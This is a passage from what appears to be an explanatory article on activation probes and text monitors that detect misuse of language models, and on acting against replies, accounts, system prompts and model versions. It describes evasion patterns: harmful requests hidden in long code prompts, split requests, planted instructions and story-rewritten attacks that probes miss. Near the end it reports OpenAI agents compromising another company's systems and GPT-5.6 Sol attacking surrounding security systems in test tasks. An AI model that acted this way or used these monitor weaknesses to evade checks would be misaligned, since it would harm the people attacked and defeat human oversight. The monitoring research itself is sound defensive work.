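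Long prompts cause the same problem within a single text, because a probe scores every token. Kramár and colleagues used short prompts to train probes for Gemini and set their thresholds. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of harmless computer code. In the attacks, a short harmful request came before, after or within the code.

| How the monitor combines tokens | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
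|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Weighted average over all tokens, with learned weights | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximums | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| No probe: Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the text | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The averages miss most of the attacks, and the maximums pick up stray high scores from harmless code. The ten-token window avoids both problems fairly well because a real request is usually longer than a few tokens. Other designs that used maximums flagged from under 2% to 44% of the long harmless prompts, so a deployer has to test the exact design on prompts as long as those it will monitor. Training on long prompts also worked, with error rates of 1.2% and 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

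### How much harmless data a threshold needs

To set a threshold, a deployer scores conversations known to be harmless and picks a value that few of them exceed. If there are too few conversations, the threshold may be too low by chance.

Suppose the deployer wants at most 5% of harmless conversations to set off the alarm, and uses the highest of $m$ harmless scores as the threshold. This threshold is too low only if all $m$ conversations happened to miss the top 5% of harmless scores, which has a probability of $0.95^m$. With 58 conversations that probability is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. The deployer therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless conversations to be 95% confident of the limit. For a limit of $\alpha$, the rule is

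$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

A limit of 10% takes 29 conversations, a limit of 1% takes 299, and a limit of 0.05% takes 5,990.

A threshold set at the highest of 59 scores, the minimum number, is stricter than the 5% limit requires. On average, only one new harmless conversation in 60 would exceed it, and the alarm misses some problems that a lower threshold would catch. With more data, the deployer can choose a lower threshold with the same confidence. In one of Gao's tests, with 372 harmless cases, the twelfth-highest score was enough to meet the 5% limit.

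The calculation also assumes that the harmless cases are independent and resemble future traffic. Steps from the same task aren't independent, so a thousand steps from 20 tasks count as 20 cases. In a test on agents that use business software through a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates for setting the threshold. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.874 for predicting failed tasks, but 23 templates are too few to support even a 10% limit, so the alarm stayed off under the audit's rules.

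### Two useful monitors and one that caught nothing

Gao had enough data to set thresholds in three other tests, two of which gave useful results. In one, the monitor is meant to detect high-stakes requests, in which a bad answer could have serious consequences. In the other, it predicts, before Llama-3.2-3B has written anything, whether the model will refuse a request. The table compares monitors that use only the text with monitors that also use activations. Each "setting" is the false positive rate that the threshold should stay within with 95% confidence, and the actual rate is in brackets.

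| Monitor | AUROC | Detection rate, 5% setting | Detection rate, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, text only | 0.940 | 38% (0.3%) | 67% (5.0%) |
| High-stakes requests, text and activations | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals, text only | 0.899 | 61% (4.7%) | 74% (11.8%) |
| Refusals, text and activations | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |

For high-stakes requests, adding activations hardly changes the AUROC, but it raises detection at the 5% setting by 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43). So the AUROC can hide a large improvement in an alarm as well as a large weakness. The refusal test is flawed because 207 of its 969 requests also appear in the training data. With those requests removed, adding activations still raises detection at the 5% setting from 62% to 71%.

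Neither monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao required at both settings. That threshold is a matter of judgment, and many deployers would welcome an alarm that catches 64% of high-stakes requests and flags fewer than 1% of the rest.

The remaining test uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails, files and other material an agent reads. The monitor reads the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent just after the agent reads the planted instructions, and predicts whether the agent will carry them out. Gao ran each case ten times. A monitor that averages activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts. At the 5% setting, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once, and at the 10% setting it caught four.

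The AUROC compares single attempts, while the alarm figure counts whole cases. A case produces a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts crosses the threshold, so to avoid one, the threshold has to be above the highest of up to ten harmless scores. Gao later repeated the analysis with fewer attempts per case. At the 5% setting, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases when each case had one attempt, but 2 of 38 when each had ten. These counts are small, and the mix of cases changes with the number of attempts, but the lower detection rate with ten attempts is what one would expect from taking a maximum.

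Gao had also decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 unsafe cases, and labels the result as having insufficient support because it has 38. The shortfall matters little for the main finding, because catching none of 38 cases gives a 95% interval for the detection rate of 0 to about 9%, if the cases are independent. The test's narrow scope is a bigger limitation, as it covers one small model, one type of attack and four sets of tasks.

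The monitor that Gao named in advance as the main one reads only the last token of the request. It had an AUROC of 0.80 for whole cases and caught 2 of the 38 at the 5% setting. At the 10% setting it caught 20, but it also raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases with harmless attempts (18.7%). The threshold worked for the cases used to set it but not for the new ones, since 14 or more false alarms would have had a probability of only 0.2% if the two sets had been alike.

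An overall rate can also hide large differences between kinds of task. At the 5% setting, every correct detection and both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. The text monitor's false positive rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

### A cheap probe followed by a stronger classifier

Some deployers still have to judge conversations one at a time. A single detailed answer about making a chemical weapon may be all an attacker needs, so an alarm that depends on a user's average score rising would come too late. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built a monitor for such questions that refuses only 0.05% of requests.

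Their probe reads activations from every layer of Claude at every token. It has to give a verdict while the model is still writing, but the training examples carry only one label for each exchange between user and model. An exchange may begin harmlessly and turn harmful later, so ordinary training would punish the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues make two changes. They average the scores of 16 consecutive tokens, which keeps a single odd token from setting off the alarm, and they weight the positions in the text:

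$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, $y$ is the label of the exchange and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. A position with a score of 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −4, so the harmless opening of a harmful exchange has almost no effect on training. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight falls on the highest-scoring passage, which is the one that would cause a false alarm. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get past Claude's safeguards, either change alone reduced the number of successful attacks, and both together reduced it most.

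When the probe's score passes a low threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier. Based on the combined score, the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges sent to the classifier.

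A cascade like this works because a false alarm from the probe only triggers a second check by the classifier. The probe can therefore use a threshold low enough to catch nearly all attacks, and harmful exchanges are much more common among those the classifier checks than in overall traffic. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the probe passes on 95% of those, about one in 580 of the exchanges the classifier checks is harmful. The probe and the classifier also make different mistakes. Their scores on attempted attacks agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier gave better protection than combining the two classifiers. The system costs about one-fortieth as much as running a full classifier on every exchange.

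The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate can hardly be higher than that. But the rate is per request, so a user who makes 20 harmless requests could have up to a 1% chance of at least one refusal. It also doesn't measure how many attacks the system catches. To test that, Anthropic paid people to attack the system, and they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, and none that did so for all eight. This is strong evidence of how well the system resists determined attackers, though a future attacker may find something they missed.

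Cascades have become common. In 2025, Anthropic found that a linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, and that the probe worked as the first of two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring for the company's internal agents. Activation probes flag material, a model reviews it, an agent investigates it, and humans respond.

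For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. The system lets a prompt through if it scores below the lower threshold, flags it if it scores above the upper one, and sends anything in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, the error rate was lower than for the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. This error rate weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless security questions. The weighting is based on the judgment that occasional interruptions are acceptable for a security student but not for millions of ordinary users.

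Even so, the probe selected for these tests flagged 0.7% of short harmless prompts and missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These misses limit the whole cascade, which can't catch an attack that the probe confidently lets through.

### Labels for each part of a conversation

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained at Reflection AI to find the harmful parts of long conversations between users and an agent. The training data contained more than a million labelled chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. A language model divided the conversations into chunks and answered a series of policy questions about each one. If the answers left doubt about whether a chunk was harmful, it stayed unlabelled. The probe reads one layer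 of Reflection's model Beam and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so it can take an earlier request into account when classifying a command.

Alfano and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. They compared the probe with Kimi K3, which read each chunk along with the text before it.

| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 |
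|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful conversations detected, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged, 5% setting | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful chunks detected, 1% setting | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmful conversations detected, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |

At the 5% setting, both monitors flag at least one chunk in nearly all harmful conversations, so the probe's advantage is almost entirely in locating the harm. Part of that advantage comes from the probe flagging chunks more often in general, including 10.8% of harmless chunks, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. But the probe still did better when Alfano and colleagues compared the two at equal false positive rates.

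The 10.8% combines two very different rates. The probe flagged 0.8% of chunks in wholly harmless conversations but 21% of the harmless chunks in conversations that had harm elsewhere. The probe may therefore be reacting partly to the conversation as a whole, much as other monitors react to a prompt. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because when Alfano and colleagues read some of these flagged chunks, many seemed harmful.

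These rates imply about 13 labelled chunks per harmless conversation. If false alarms fell on chunks independently and all conversations were equally long, the probe would flag roughly 10% of harmless conversations. It flagged 5.4%, so false alarms do accumulate over a conversation, but more slowly than they would if they were independent.

Alfano and colleagues also trained the same type of probe twice, once with a label for each chunk and once with a single label for each conversation. They measured a version of the AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%, on which chance is 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The probe trained with chunk labels scored 0.900 on requests and 0.863 on the model's replies and actions, compared with 0.641 and 0.614 for the probe trained with conversation labels. On whole conversations, the probe trained with conversation labels did slightly better,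 scoring 0.958 against 0.947. The same pattern appeared at all three learning rates they tried. A developer who checked only whole conversations would therefore have chosen the probe that is much worse at finding the harmful reply.

An alarm also has to come in time to block harm. In 66% of the 2,828 harmful test conversations, the probe raised its first alarm before or within the first harmful chunk. It raised the alarm later in 28% and never in 6%. On recordings of successful attacks against Beam, the probe would have cut the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attackers hadn't faced the probe, and could have adapted to it if they had.

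Many of the harmless test conversations concerned security and were hard to judge, so a 5% false positive rate on them is less of a problem for a service that blocks conversations than it sounds. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at the 5% setting and 0.09% at the 1% setting. Kimi K3, which judged whole sessions, flagged even fewer.

### Conditions behind the successes

The monitors from Google, Anthropic and Reflection all look for harm that a reader can see in the text. A request for help with an attack is usually recognisable even when disguised, and language models that read the text do nearly as well as the probes or better. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower weighted error than the probe Google selected, and the classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly outperformed Anthropic's probe. The probes' main advantage is that they can check every token with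 very little computation. These results are weak evidence that an alarm would work for an invented date or a sincere-sounding lie, because the text may show no sign of either.

Dense labels help the probe learn which passage is harmful. Alfano and colleagues found that detection was still improving at a million labelled chunks. Anthropic's training method partly makes up for having only one label per exchange by concentrating on the passages that already score highest. Neither approach is easy to copy for a trait such as sycophancy, because judges may disagree about a single reply and few people have any labelled chunks.

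The data also have to resemble the traffic the monitor will run on. Google trained its probes on ordinary user traffic and on harmless security questions that look like attacks. Anthropic trained its probe on synthetic conversations, but Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for their tests on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. More than half of Reflection's training conversations came from deployment, but its probe still did worse on those than on synthetic ones. At the 1% setting, it caught 92% of harmful conversations from the company's synthetic attacks but 73% of those from deployment. At the 5% setting, it flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic conversations and 6.9% of harmless deployment conversations, so a threshold checked only on synthetic data would have produced nearly three times the expected rate of false alarms in use.

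## Choosing what to act on: a reply, a user, a system prompt or a model

A monitor that is too inaccurate on single replies to justify blocking them may still help a deployer decide which accounts to review, which system prompts to change or which model to hold back. The deployer can average more scores for an account, system prompt or model than for a single reply, but a mistake about one of them usually does more harm.

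| Unit | What the monitor has to show | Time to a verdict | Possible responses | Who a false alarm hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | This reply is harmful | Seconds | Block it, pause it for a second check, switch to a weaker model | One user, briefly |
| Conversation | The exchange has turned harmful | Minutes to hours | End it, pause the agent, send it to a reviewer | One user, who may lose work in progress |
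| User account | This user's traffic is worse than that of similar users | Days to months | Warn, refuse more requests, review, suspend | One user, who may lose all access |
| System prompt | The model behaves worse under this prompt than under comparable ones | One test run, before launch | Ask for changes, review, withdraw | A business and its customers |
| Model version | The model behaves worse than the version before it | One test run, before release | Retrain, hold the release | Everyone waiting for the model |

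### Replies

Blocking a reply requires the most accuracy from a monitor, because the system must act on a single score without time to collect more. A false alarm can do little harm, though, if the system can undo it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes such a design for two of the three GPT-5.6 models. When activation classifiers indicate that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check finds no harm, the text resumes after a brief delay.

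Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5, deliberately setting the model's safety classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably harmless. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, although the same question soon got a normal response. Mistakes like this are irritating, but the user still gets an answer.

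Checking every reply with a probe takes little compute, so a deployer can do that and judge accounts too. Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% drop in output speed with 64 simultaneous users and the probe running on one additional GPU.

### Conversations

A conversation gives a monitor more information than a single reply does, but the extra history helps only if the monitor judges the right thing. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this on about 6,200 records of AI agents performing tasks. Their monitors are language models that read text, not activations. In some records, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In others, an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email.

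Each harmful record has a marked window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first alarm falls inside this window. The table shows four of the 17 monitors tested, all run on the model Gemma 4 26B, with thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless records.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split requests: detected | Split requests: first alarm in window | Planted instructions: detected | Planted instructions: first alarm in window |
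|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole history | All the tasks together | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | |
| Whole history | The agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Passages extracted from the history | The extracted passages | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Reading the history raises detection of split requests from 78% to more than 90%. But the monitor that judged all the tasks together failed on planted instructions, with an AUROC of 0.52, and even its strictest threshold flagged 63% of the harmless records. Pramod and colleagues built the harmful and harmless records from the same openings, including the planted text, and in the harmless ones the agent ignores the instructions. A monitor that reacts to the opening gives both kinds nearly the same score, which is also why activation monitors fail to tell apart replies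 to one prompt. When the monitor had the same history but judged only the agent's latest action, the AUROC rose to 0.985.

Even the best monitor's first alarm on split requests fell inside the window only about half the time. That figure is optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold using the test data. Fixing thresholds in advance lowered these timing scores by about 12 percentage points on average. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early alarm may interrupt harmless work if it stops the agent, but it gives a reviewer more time if it only queues the conversation for review.

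Whether a monitor should flag a refused request depends on how the flag will be used. Pramod and colleagues copied the split-request records and changed the copies so that the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. With most of the language models tested, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. That is the right standard for blocking replies, but a refused request is still evidence when judging the account.

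An agent that follows planted instructions may do serious harm, but the user is the victim, so counting the conversation against the user's account would punish the wrong person. A deployer therefore needs separate scores for what the user asked and what the model did. Labels for each part of a conversation make separate scoring possible. Alfano and colleagues want their probe's score to rise at a harmful request and fall again if the model refuses.

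The benchmark has some weaknesses. One Gemma model wrote the agents' replies and simulated the tools for nearly all of it. Language models also marked where the harm begins in the split-request records, and when two models labelled the same 40 records, they chose the same message in 67.5% of them. A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for blocking ordinary traffic, and Pramod and colleagues warn against reading their AUROCs as evidence that the monitors are ready for that use.

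### User accounts

Suppose 20 of a service's 10,000 accounts belong to people who misuse it. A monitor that pools each account's scores has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 18 of the bad accounts and about 100 of the 9,980 good ones, so only 15% of the flagged accounts are bad. Suspending them all would punish about 100 innocent people. The monitor is still very useful for choosing accounts to review, because reviewers can find 18 of the 20 bad accounts by reading 118 instead of 10,000.

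Those rates are optimistic for a weak monitor. If single-conversation scores have an AUROC of 0.60, the monitor needs about 100 independent conversations per account to reach those rates. If an account's scores correlate at 0.1, no number of conversations is enough. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor would then flag at most 2 of the 20 bad accounts, along with the same 100 good ones.

Users are hard to judge because a deployer can't give them all the same test and because their traffic is mixed. Someone who uses a chatbot to write scam messages may also use it for recipes and tax questions, and those conversations bring the user's average monitor score closer to normal.

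Account verdicts are also slow. If a verdict needs 50 conversations, it takes 25 days for someone who has two a day. Google's *Additional usage policies* allow prompts and outputs from the Gemini API to be kept for abuse monitoring for up to 55 days. If the scores are deleted with the text, anyone who has much less than one conversation a day will never accumulate 50. A late verdict can still prevent most of the harm from a fraud that needs hundreds of messages, but not harm that takes a single answer. A deployer therefore still has to check every reply for the most dangerous subjects, however good the account's record.

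Repeated checks add to the false alarms. If the deployer checks every account weekly and the errors fall on good users at random, 41% of them will have at least one false alarm within a year. If the errors come from users' lasting interests, the monitor will flag the same hundred or so people every week. The total number of false alarms is the same, but the second pattern is much harder on the people it affects.

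A flag can also lead to a milder response than suspension. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of risky requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the monitoring systems use more context for these users.

This is a sensible way to use weak evidence. In the example, suppose that all 10,000 accounts are equally active, that 10% of a bad user's conversations are harmful, and that a second monitor, which judges single conversations, detects 80% of harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 1%. About 0.2% of its alarms would be correct in accounts without a flag, compared with 55% in the 118 flagged accounts. But this gain depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If the interests that got good users flagged also raise the second monitor's false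 positive rate to 10% in those users' accounts, only 12% of its alarms across the flagged accounts would be correct.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do about accounts

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. The January 2026 version lists 1.45 million for the previous six months. These figures don't separate bans for what users wrote from bans for other reasons, such as signing up from an unsupported location.

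Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. In the second half of 2024, it overturned 1,500 bans against 36,000 appeals, or about 4%, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

These numbers barely narrow down the rate of wrongful bans, because there was only one appeal for every 29 bans. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, 0.4% of bans were mistakes. If those people were wrongly banned at the same rate that appeals succeeded, about 1.2 million bans were mistakes. The true number is probably somewhere in between, since innocent people have more reason to appeal.

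Appeals are therefore a poor substitute for reviewing accounts before suspending them. If the service suspended all 118 flagged accounts in the example, and innocent users appealed at ten times Anthropic's overall rate, about 65 of the 100 innocent users would still not appeal.

When an account reaches a set risk threshold for biological, chemical or cybersecurity misuse, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes human review. The company may then monitor the account more closely, restrict it, ask the user to apply for a trusted-access programme, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for work that can serve either attack or defence.

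OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. OpenAI can extend a ban to the same person's other accounts, and it notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal.

Google may send a project for manual review if it consistently shows suspicious activity. The company may contact the developer by email, limit or pause access, and as a last resort close the account, which can also end access to other Google services. Google Cloud has a similar policy for business customers. It may ask the customer for clarification, and may suspend access if the customer doesn't deal with the problem or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

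Anthropic gives the clearest sign that activations play a part in enforcement. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new probes for cyber misuse and said the company was updating its enforcement workflows to use them. They added that Anthropic might block malicious traffic in real time, and that this would create friction for legitimate research.

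Activations probably have some influence on which accounts OpenAI reviews, but the connection is less direct. Activation classifiers help select conversations for a second model to judge, and the monitoring systems as a whole help select accounts for review. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among the company's detection methods, but doesn't mention activations.

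Google runs probes in Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues present their work as a supplement to measures aimed at users. Google's usage policies mention only "automated systems". None of these documents describes averaging an account's activation scores, although one would expect that use from the arithmetic of pooling.

Users' reports suggest what mistakes look like, though they are weak evidence. In the forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a user reports losing an OpenAI account after using ChatGPT only to summarise and sort job candidates' employment histories. Someone replying to another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, mentions a "mass suspension event" on July 5, 2026, which OpenAI had listed as resolved in its status updates. The reply doesn't include the cause, but one fault in a shared system can evidently affect many accounts.

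### Security researchers, novelists and people in distress

The most serious objection to flagging users is that a monitor may flag them for the topic of their work rather than for misuse. In its account of the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notes that penetration testing and exploit development are dangerous in the wrong hands but are also part of the daily work of security professionals. The two cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. That information may not appear in the conversation, and then no monitor can recover it from the activations.

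Averaging can't remove this error, because a security researcher's conversations all tend to score high for the same innocent reason. The false alarms may fall mostly on one group. Suppose 200 of the 9,980 good users in the example are security researchers, and the monitor flags 30% of them. They would account for 60 of the 100 false alarms, and the false alarm rate for everyone else would be 0.4%.

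A monitor for persona drift would have similar trouble with other groups. A model moves away from its usual assistant character when users ask for a particular literary voice or talk about emotional distress, so the accounts of novelists and grieving people could rank near the top.

One remedy is to compare each user with others who have similar interests. The deployer would then flag only the researchers whose scores are unusually high for a researcher, rather than all of them. This removes the average effect of the topic, but the deployer needs enough similar users and first has to work out what kind of user each person is.

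Another remedy is to verify users. OpenAI's trusted-access programmes let vetted security professionals and life-science organisations do more sensitive work, while monitoring continues. Verification most benefits people who can prove who they are and what work they do, and a novelist who writes about poisoners has no comparable proof to offer.

When a user seems to be in distress, changing the model's reply is better than suspending the account. OpenAI says ChatGPT offers local crisis resources and encourages people to contact professionals or someone they trust. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help the model notice when risk emerges gradually. If evidence from earlier messages changes only the reply, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary offer of help, whereas a suspension could cut someone off when they need support.

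### Privacy

To judge an account, a deployer has to link a person's conversations and keep some record of them. In their ethics statement, Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". The main argument for accepting some of this surveillance is that a user can spread harm over many conversations that each look harmless, and no check on single replies will reliably catch it.

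Activation monitors could reduce the intrusion, because a deployer can store one number per conversation and delete the text. The number may still be sensitive, for instance if it measures signs of distress. It is also hard to challenge, because a reviewer can't tell from a score of 0.93 whether the user was planning an attack or writing a thriller, and a user who appeals has nothing specific to answer. To review a flag fairly, the deployer needs the text of at least the conversations that led to it.

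OpenAI's rules for business customers show the same tension. Some customers have an agreement that OpenAI won't retain their data. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may block single suspicious requests from these customers, and may also limit access for a user or a whole organisation once suspicious activity passes a threshold. OpenAI presumably keeps some count of that activity but not the text, which would make a mistaken verdict harder to correct.

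### System prompts and the businesses behind them

Weak monitors are better suited to judging system prompts than users. A service with 10,000 users might have 200 system prompts, so a false positive rate of 1% would produce two false alarms instead of 100. A reviewer can read both prompts in full. System prompts also stay in place long enough to test. The deployer can ask the model the same questions under each one, which makes the averages much easier to compare.

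The deployer can also test before launch, so no customers have to go through 50 conversations first. The monitor doesn't need to be able to rank two replies to the same prompt, because the deployer only needs to know which prompts tend to produce bad replies.

The test still covers only the questions it includes. A model may follow a harmful instruction only when a certain kind of customer appears, as one of the models in *Telling FIBS* did, so the questions have to come from varied users and situations. The deployer also has to repeat the test whenever someone edits the prompt. Some businesses insert different text for each user, such as a purchase history, so they have no single prompt to test.

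A bad result for a system prompt is evidence about the business that wrote it, but bad traffic from the business's users is much weaker evidence. If 0.2% of users are bad, as in the example, a business with 500 customers has a 63% chance of having at least one. A deployer who suspended every business with a bad user would therefore suspend most businesses of that size.

OpenAI can distinguish a user from the business customer if the business sends an identifier for each of its users. If suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend the one user responsible, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. The suspension lasts seven days unless an appeal ends it sooner.

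A fixed set of test questions can help a deployer decide whom to investigate. If a chatbot's scores are normal on these questions but high in live traffic, the cause may be a few users or the subject that all the users ask about, and is probably not the system prompt. Comparing the chatbot's users with one another can help separate the first two explanations, because they share a system prompt and often a subject.

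### Model versions

A developer releases few models and can test each one for as long as necessary. Errors are more serious, because a missed fault reaches every user and a false alarm delays the release for all of them. But the developer has time to investigate every alarm thoroughly.

OpenAI tests new models on conversations from real use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow this use of their data, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. An automated grader labelled the results. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5 to compare the two models under the same conditions. The simulated rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the rates in GPT-5.5's actual replies.

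Two differences between the models were statistically significant. The rate of forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and the rate of forbidden replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories, so either difference could be due to chance. Because these rates are so low, a developer needs about 185,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% at that significance level.

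Activation scores from the same runs might find differences between two versions of one model with less data, as in Nghiem and colleagues' test with 115 fixed prompts. They are harder to use for two different models. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns of activations differ, so a score of 2 from one model may not mean the same as a score of 2 from another. A developer could make the scores comparable by running both models' replies through a third model and reading that model's activations, but the scores would then reflect only what is in the text.

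In the weeks before September 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model while it strengthened the safeguards. It attributed the delay to the model's skill at cyberattacks and an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems, not to activation scores.

One of the tests that followed the incident gave agents very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI describes a separate comparison on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

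A difference between 56% and zero would be obvious after ten runs, even without an activation monitor. Averaged activation scores are more useful when a change in the model has not yet shown up in its replies, as with the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Such a reading may not justify holding a release, but it gives the developer a reason to examine the training data and run more tests before release.
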